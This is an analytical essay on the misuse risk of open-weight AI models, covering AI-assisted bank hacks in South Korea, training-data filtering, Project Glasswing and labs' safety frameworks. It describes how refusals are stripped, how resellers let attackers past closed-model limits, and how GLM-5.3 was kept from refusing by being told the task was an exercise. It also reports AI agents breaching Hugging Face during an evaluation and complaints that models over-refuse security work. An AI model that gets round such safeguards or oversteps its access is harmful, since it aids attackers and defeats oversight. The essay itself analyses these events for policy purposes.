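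Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The delay gave Z.ai's partners two weeks to look for flaws in the model before everyone else had it. The model's refusals still did not hold up after release, and a few more weeks probably would not have changed that, because people can remove refusals so cheaply.

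### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. This safeguard can still work after the weights are released, because anyone who wants the skill has to train the model to have it, which takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise. Removing refusals is much easier, since the model already has the skill.

In the best-known test of the idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data and others on data from which they had removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. To find these documents, they searched for a list of related terms, then used a small classifier to decide which of the matches to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent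 to the training computation. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Researchers tried to restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had added safeguards only after the main training. This resistance would stop someone with a few hundred documents and a rented computer, but probably not a well-funded state laboratory, which has the documents and could train for longer.

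When the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of GLM-5.3. The experiments can't show whether a far larger model might work out some of the missing information from ordinary biology.

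Moonshot tried something similar with hacking on a frontier-scale model, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33, so the removal reduced the gain the new model would otherwise have made by only about a sixth. AISI later tested the published model with this safeguard in place and found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

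Filtering the training data worked much less well for hacking than for biology, perhaps partly because of how hard each developer tried. But the two subjects also differ. The most dangerous biological knowledge sits in a fairly small body of specialist text, which most users would never miss. Hacking draws on skills that developers want a model to have, such as reading unfamiliar code, understanding why a program crashes, and keeping track of a long task. Even if a developer removes every description of an attack, a model that is excellent at fixing software still has most of the skills needed to break it. GLM-5.3 fits this explanation, since Z.ai got a large gain in hacking by giving an existing coding model more practice. Someone else with enough computing power could presumably give Kimi K3.1 Pro similar practice.

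Data removal therefore looks promising for biology but rather weak for hacking. Developers must also be willing to do it before training, because nobody else can do it reliably once the weights are public.

### Attacks that investigators have linked to open models

The strongest public evidence comes from South Korea, where someone broke into a series of banks and other financial companies from late September to early October 2026 and took customers' data. Shinhan Bank said the breach exposed the names, telephone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. Elsewhere, the number of people affected ranged from 89 at Hana Bank to about 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank.

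The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server on which the attacker had left folders open. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the server was running ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses a language model to search a network for weaknesses and break in. Its main model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model work on a computer. Investigators had the attacker's own configuration files and chat histories, so the evidence that these models were used is unusually strong.

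The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In one chat, the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but had earlier given a birth date that would make the person 19 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). CrowdStrike cannot firmly connect these details with the attacker (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*), and the South Korean police had not identified anyone. The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, which is a strange question to ask after the theft. It might suggest an amateur whom AI had made dangerous, but a skilled hacker new to the Korean market could have asked it too.

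It is also unclear how much the public weights mattered. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). If so, the attacker didn't run the main model privately. The reseller might have been running its own copy of a DeepSeek model, which requires access to the weights. Or it might have been passing requests on to DeepSeek, which it could also have done with a closed model. Grok is a closed model, and its safeguards did not stop this attacker from using it. The case is therefore good evidence that a criminal found Chinese models useful, but weaker evidence that keeping their weights private would have prevented the breaches.

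CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a separate espionage campaign in which a group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" in its names for groups it connects with China. A state-backed group would presumably have managed some of this without AI, and the gain may be mostly in how many targets it can attack at once.

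Official totals for South Korea are larger than what CrowdStrike has traced. On 6 October, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that at least 68,000 people were affected at seven institutions. Eight days later, the financial regulator counted 16 companies and about 100,000 records, but it only suspected that AI agents were behind all the attacks (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). After the cyberattacks, demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3 per cent in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). The breaches may explain only part of the fall, since deposits also move for other reasons.

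On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency mentions both routes together, so it is unclear from its statement how much of the rise comes from open weights.

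Reported breaches have risen sharply in Japan, but the link to open models is weaker still. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. People think AI was involved in many of these breaches, but nobody has published a count or named the models. One flaw in a widely used program could also produce hundreds of reports at once. The link to open models is also uncertain in an attack on Taiwan's government, in which the security company Dream found open-source AI agents, as Axios reported in August, because an agent's software can be open source while the model it uses is closed.

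### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Some of the evidence suggests that downloadable models still have limited ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 attacks in ExploitBench. Its score of 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, came from partial progress, such as making the program crash in a way that would help an attacker. Kimi K3 finished the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. The designers had deliberately built a route through that network, and the model started with a foothold in it.

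This was good evidence in July that the best open models couldn't yet do the most dangerous part of the job. That changed three weeks later, when Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. The testers had also turned off the American models' main safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and the American models, the difference in usefulness was probably smaller than the difference in scores.

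Benchmark scores can also overstate what a model adds in real attacks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that in the original CyberGym paper, manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only nine new flaws. An attacker has to do that checking or pay for a model good enough to do it. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Pogorelec. A model that finds flaws by comparing a program with its memory of the correct version will do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. But many real targets run open-source code, so that memory can still help an attacker.

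The added risk from downloadable weights also depends on what attackers could do without them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. The GuidePoint consultant said that month that much of the AI-written attack code in circulation was poor, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at scale. Tools like ARTEX, which package that skill, may have changed this by the autumn. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that much of the danger lies in the software around a model.

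The victims' security mattered as well. South Korea's regulator found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial companies it reviewed, and its chairman admitted to parliament that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The British agency said that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Open models seem so far to have made ordinary crime easier. For a catastrophic attack, such as shutting down a country's power supply, attackers would have to beat much better defences, and the evidence from banks does little to show whether they could.

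The evidence is thinner in biology, where there is no comparable public record of attacks, so researchers rely on tests of knowledge and experiments with volunteers. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asked practical laboratory questions that are hard to answer by searching online. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions chosen for their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. By this measure, anyone with access to o3 could get better advice from it than from most virologists.

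Experiments with people have found much smaller effects. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave 50 biologists and 50 students written tasks about making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

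*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that tested laboratory work rather than written plans. In it, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Some could use the language models of mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with models and 7 per cent of those without completed the core sequence, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The best estimate was that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

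These results suggest that handling cells and noticing a failed experiment held novices back more than missing information did. But they are weak grounds for confidence about late 2026, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and open models are now more capable than the closed ones the volunteers used. A small uplift could also matter far more in biology than in hacking. If AI raises a thousand criminals' chances of robbing a bank, banks will see the losses and adapt, but one successful engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone adapted.

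### What one country's access limits still achieve

Suppose an attack requires a model of at least ability *c*. Let *F* be the ability of the best closed model and *O* the ability of the best open one. If American labs keep criminals away from their best models, they can block the attacks for which

*O < c ≤ F*

A criminal whose attack needs less than *O* can download a model, so the American limits mostly just change which model they use. No current model is capable enough for an attack that needs more than *F*. The limits therefore protect against attacks that fall between *O* and *F*. The size of that range depends on the lag, and protection against any given attack ends when an open model catches up. For the attack-building skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, the protection lasted at most the five months until GLM-5.3, and less if GPT-5.5's safeguards failed to stop the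 people who wanted that skill.

People also get around the limits on closed models. Illicit resellers give people access under other customers' names, and the Korean attacker apparently didn't need to break into anything to use Grok and Claude Code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes a little too far in doubting that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading at all. He asked Hall, "What's the alternative?", but when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, a few months without public access can keep the most serious attacks out of reach while software companies fix the flaws it finds. If one lab releases such a model without limits, everyone loses that time.

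Once an equally capable open model exists, the old limits on a closed model prevent much less misuse. They still stop careless or impulsive users, and they may leave records that help the police. But strict refusals also turn away defenders, some of whom already use Chinese models for that reason. A lab in this position would probably prevent more harm by reserving its strictest limits for capabilities that its newest model has and no open model does.

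The protection would last beyond the lag only if the labs that are behind also held back. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. For hacking, all of them would need to delay or withhold their best weights, since a single release is enough for every attacker. For biology, a developer could still publish its model after filtering the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which can be done at little cost and would leave the model just as useful to nearly all customers. But every developer would have to do this, because someone looking for that knowledge would download whichever model had not been filtered.

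## Preparing defences before a capability spreads

It seems unlikely that all of those developers will hold back. Many people therefore plan for a dangerous capability to spread, and try to use the months before it does. The first lab to reach the capability gives early access to the organisations that look after browsers, banks and power grids. Those organisations then find and fix their own weaknesses before a comparable open model comes out.

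### Why followers arrive soon after the leader

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a new capability tends to appear at the richest labs and then spread. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so training a model to any given standard costs less each year. More developers can then afford to reach that standard (the access effect). But every developer, including the richest, can also train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The labs that spend the most therefore stay ahead, while their earlier capabilities become affordable to other developers.

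As a rough illustration, suppose the leader spends *R* times as much as a follower, and the cost of reaching a given standard falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's standard after log *R* / log *g* years. If the leader spends three times as much and costs fall by two thirds a year, the follower stays one year behind as long as those two numbers hold. Real followers can be less far behind, because they also learn from published research and train on the leader's outputs.

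In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that a government can watch the frontier by tracking a few enormous computing clusters, but keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from criminals means watching more people every year as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to what would happen if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

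Toner therefore treats the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI calls much the same period preparation time. Toner thinks two good ways to lengthen it are for labs to delay the open release of a new capability, and for researchers to get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that defenders can start earlier.

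*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who builds and gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It calls for more effort to reduce the harm from capabilities that do spread, by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage. With an attack on a power grid, for example, police might arrest the attackers beforehand, patched software might stop the attack, or engineers might use spare equipment to restore the supply quickly, which helps even when the patches come too late.

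### How a shorter lag lengthens exposure

Suppose a defence takes *D* months to deploy, counting from the day a leading lab reaches the dangerous capability, and a comparable open model comes out after a lag of *L* months. The time during which attackers have the capability and defenders aren't ready is

*exposure = max(0, D − L)*

The table shows what happens to a quick defence and a slow one if the lag falls from 10 months to 5.

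| Time to deploy the defence | Exposure with a 10-month lag | Exposure with a 5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 months | 1 month |
| 18 months | 8 months | 13 months |

The shorter lag also changes which work is worth doing. Speeding up the six-month defence has no benefit if the lag is 10 months, because the defence is ready in time, but if the lag is 5 months, finishing it one month sooner removes its one month of exposure. Each month saved on the slow defence removes a month of exposure with either lag.

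The formula assumes that defenders start work on the first day. Getting access to the leading model two months late would cut their preparation time by two months, while a good forecast that let them start three months early would add three. The formula also treats deployment as a single date, although one hospital may install a fix in a week and another may take a year. Finally, it measures time rather than harm, and a month of exposure to a pandemic could be far worse than a year of exposure to bank fraud.

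The lag before a capability spreads can also be shorter than expected. Toner worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. GLM-5.3 came fairly close to this, since Z.ai built it by training GLM-5.2's base model further. Toner is also pessimistic about very fast progress, which might make several new kinds of attack possible at once. Nor does Toner claim that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take control themselves.

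### Mythos Preview and its defenders

The largest test of this strategy began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without making it generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the model with Opus 4.6 at turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this, and the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which other labs were also pursuing. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automatic bug-finding tools had, but thought the transition might be "tumultuous".

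Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the eleven launch partners that got the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", in a statement that Willison reproduced.

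Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By late May, people had checked 1,752 of these and found that about nine in ten were real and six in ten were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, well under the lag, but they were arriving faster than people could deal with them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

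In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not support with details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a fair reason for withholding details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It also expected more patches as the usual 90-day disclosure period ran out. Mozilla's results are some evidence that Mythos was better, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But Schneier was right that finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it.

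Anthropic restricted access so tightly that some important defenders had to wait. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the American cyber defence agency CISA didn't have the model, although other parts of the government were using it. According to Defense One, CISA got access in June, but the White House had not yet set clear rules for using it. CPO Magazine reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to wait until the June expansion. GARP (2026) quotes a vice chair of the Federal Reserve as saying that banks of all sizes were concerned about access.

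The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later. By then, the launch partners had had nearly five months to prepare, and the organisations that joined in June about half as long.

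The programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). Yet Anthropic conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It promised free scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for operators of critical infrastructure.

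The five months seem to have been enough for companies with their own engineers to fix much of their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own software. The head start was probably too short for volunteers and operators of old industrial equipment, because a better tool for finding flaws does not by itself give them more people to fix those flaws.

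### When a fix helps the attacker

Installing a patch also takes time. In an open-source program such as Firefox, an attacker can read a fix once developers add it to the public code and work out what was wrong. Users remain vulnerable until the next release reaches them, a period security researchers call the patch gap. Attackers used to need considerable skill to exploit it.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could build such exploits. The Epoch AI team designed the test to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, the model, GLM-5.3, could use only information public when that version came out. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

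GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers told GLM-5.3 that the task was a security exercise, and it never refused. No company that hosted the model blocked the work. The same approach failed against Google Chrome, though the team spent around $100,000 on it.

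A newcomer would have to spend more than $1,000. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal group would have to do some of that preparation too, although it could then reuse or sell the result. The six successes were also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

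The study is still strong evidence that an ability Anthropic restricted in April was cheaply available by the autumn. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It could also do this with Windows, whose source code isn't public, so keeping code closed offers only limited protection. Ament and colleagues did not test open models on closed code.

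For the patch gap, the exposure formula works in days rather than months. If a published fix waits seven days for the next weekly release and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users are exposed for five days, plus however long they take to install the update. Early access programmes may make this worse for a while, because they produce thousands of fixes that attackers can study. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to users faster, and avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already release updates weekly, but the researchers doubt that this is fast enough.

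Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend. Evidence from one browser couldn't settle that question, because Mozilla can update Firefox on most of its users' computers within weeks, whereas a water company may run the same control software for twenty years.

### Whether to keep strong models from most defenders

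Saxe worries most about models that criminals can run privately, and thinks it is wrong to restrict the strongest closed models. Saxe would rather help defenders adopt AI quickly, even if attackers sometimes gain access to the closed models too. Security vendors also need the best models, because most organisations buy their defences from them. Saxe adds that defenders had fixed flaws found by frontier models much faster than attackers had exploited new ones. This supports wider access, but the restrictions may partly explain the attackers' slow start.

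The best-known example in this dispute comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems and took some passwords and keys. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents were OpenAI's and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, Hugging Face first tried frontier models through commercial services. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

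Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. The company now advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It added that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

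Other defenders have had similar trouble. A practitioner at Suzu Labs told SC Media that they still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He mentioned a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that American models refused to work on. Z.ai made a related argument for its own approach, telling Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

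Sacks's rule makes sense for routine work that any open model can do, but in April no open model could match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Just Security noted that restricting release "only buys time", and that one group had already got unauthorised access to Mythos through a supplier. But a few months' delay is very useful to a company that can patch its products in two months.

Hugging Face's experience is better evidence for widening access than for ending the restrictions. The filters need not have stopped the company if it had already been on a list of trusted defenders. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered security teams three levels of access, while Anthropic's general models continued to block most cybersecurity work. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may still not have time to apply, and nobody can wait for approval during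 a break-in. An open model is useful in those cases even if it is a few months behind, because reading logs and fixing ordinary flaws rarely requires the best model.

### Why biology takes longer

Toner applies the same strategy to biology, but defences there take much longer to deploy. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later, which was extraordinarily fast. Even so, at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

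People can't start work on a vaccine for a particular engineered pathogen until they know what it is, but they can build defences beforehand that work against many pathogens. Toner's list includes broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than expert recommendations.

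DNA-synthesis screening is meant to stop an attack earlier. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens and check the customer's identity. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. But the protection follows the weakest-link pattern, because a buyer rejected by one company can try another that does not screen, perhaps in another country. Rules developed under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but did not bind foreign suppliers selling to private customers abroad.

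Disease surveillance also depends on many countries, though it does not fail completely if one is missing. Each extra laboratory that tests patients or sewage improves the chance of noticing an outbreak early. Governments may hesitate to report outbreaks, since other countries may respond by closing borders or restricting trade. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in late 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025, but left a disputed part on sharing pathogen samples for later talks.

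If an international screening system took three years to set up, exposure would last 26 months with a 10-month lag and 31 months with a 5-month lag. The shorter lag adds five months, but most of the exposure would occur with either lag. How early the work starts matters far more. In 2025 Toner judged that preparation time had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its Deep Research tool as on the cusp of giving such help.

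Attackers also need longer to prepare in biology. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits in under two days, but the novices in the laboratory trial struggled with basic steps whether or not they had a language model. If an attacker needs another *A* months after getting the model, exposure becomes *max(0, D − L − A)*. With a defence that takes three years, a 5-month lag and an attacker who needs a year, exposure would be 19 months. Nobody knows what *A* is, and it could be much shorter for a trained virologist than for a novice.

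A government can prepare some biological defences without other countries' cooperation. For example, it can stockpile reusable respirators for the people who run its hospitals, power stations and food supply. The respirators would help against almost any airborne pathogen, and the government could probably buy them faster than it could negotiate a treaty. They could keep essential services running while scientists worked on a vaccine, though they wouldn't stop an outbreak from reaching the country.

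## Safety practices at the labs that follow the leaders

The danger a new open-weight model adds depends partly on what its developer does before publishing it. The broadest comparison of these practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. With an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Z.ai averaged 0.88, Alibaba 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and the French company Mistral 0.33.

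Nationality explains only part of the difference in scores. The American company xAI averaged 0.65, below two of the three Chinese companies, and the French company Mistral came last even though the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

### The labs compared item by item

The table describes each lab's flagship model and public record as of 3 June 2026, unless an entry gives another date. The experts did not grade incident reporting or alignment research separately, so the last two columns show their grades for the wider areas that include them. The experts did not grade Moonshot.

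| Developer | Published safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests before release | Outside testing before release | Information sharing, including incident reports | Existential safety, including alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published (Opus 4.7) | UK AISI | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published (GPT-5.5) | Five named organisations | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Three named companies | B- | D |
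| xAI | Yes | Partial (Grok 4.1) | None specified | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | No details published (GLM-5) | None for GLM-5; security partners had GLM-5.3 early (August 2026) | D | F |
| Alibaba | No | None published (Qwen 3.5 Max) | None known | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not until 3 December 2026 | None published (V4) | None known | D- | F |
| Mistral | No | None published (Mistral Large 3) | None known | D- | F |
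| Moonshot | Not assessed | Exploit-writing (Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI, before the planned release of the weights (Kimi K3, July 2026) | Not graded | Not graded |

In a safety framework, a lab sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai and Mistral both signed a commitment to publish one by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Neither had done so by June 2026.

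The leading labs' capability tests are fairly elaborate. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get the model's help with known weapons, and it tested whether the model could help someone get past DNA-synthesis screening. Z.ai told the institute that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety tests, but it published no details of those tests. It reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds software flaws, but only to show the model's skill, whereas Anthropic ran CyberGym on Opus 4.7 as part of its risk assessment.

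Moonshot did something closer to a risk assessment in October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the launch announcement as unusually frank about how the company measured and then reduced the model's ability to write exploits. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with further training. The reduction could only be partial because leaving hacking material out of that training would not have removed what Kimi K3 had already learned. This may help explain why the new model still did so well in AISI's attack tests.

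Outside testing is weaker than the table suggests, even at the leading companies. OpenAI gave outside testers a version of GPT-5.5 without the usual refusals, but its staff were already using the model widely before the testers finished. None of the nine companies had an independent expert check its safety evaluations. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot had started selling access but before the date it had set for publishing the weights. Moonshot may not have been involved, since access was already on sale.

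Little information about incidents is public. Alibaba disclosed a case in which an AI agent acted without permission, and the reviewers thought the company had handled it properly. They also credited Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, so the government may know of incidents that the public doesn't. But those rules were written for breaches and outages, and might not cover a model that deceives its developer.

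Z.ai and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams, and some of Z.ai's safety research goes into its products. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They saw little sign that any of the labs behind the leaders had a credible plan for controlling systems much more capable than today's. The leading labs publish a lot of alignment research, but the reviewers gave even Anthropic and OpenAI only a D+ in this area because they did not think either had an explicit strategy.

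### DeepSeek's new policy

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will assess open-weight releases separately from its own online service (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Before it publishes any model's weights, it will test the model with the service's filters switched off.

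DeepSeek's policy sorts models into three tiers in each risk area. An L1 model is less capable than the best open-weight model, and the company may publish it after ordinary safety checks. An L2 model matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the closed frontier. It needs further risk analysis and an ethics committee's approval. An L3 model matches or beats the frontier, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and a red line. If the risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

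A single lab can reasonably define the tiers by comparison with other models, because publishing a model that is worse at hacking than one already available adds very little danger. But if every open-weight developer does the same, the level of hacking ability that counts as ordinary could keep rising without anyone deciding that the new level is acceptable. Suppose DeepSeek approves an L2 model that is slightly better at hacking than Moonshot's best. Under the same rules, Moonshot could then publish a model just below DeepSeek's as L1, with no special approval.

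The red lines are supposed to prevent this, so much depends on where DeepSeek draws them. The company will record the safety margin internally, and the committee's seven or more members come from its own management, safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The policy is still a real change from June, when DeepSeek had no safety framework and the reviewers gave it an F for that.

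### What the American government tested

Published documents are indirect evidence of a model's safety, but CAISI has also tested some Chinese models directly. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. It rated the model's hacking ability about equal to that of Opus 4.6, in line with AISI's results on narrow tasks.

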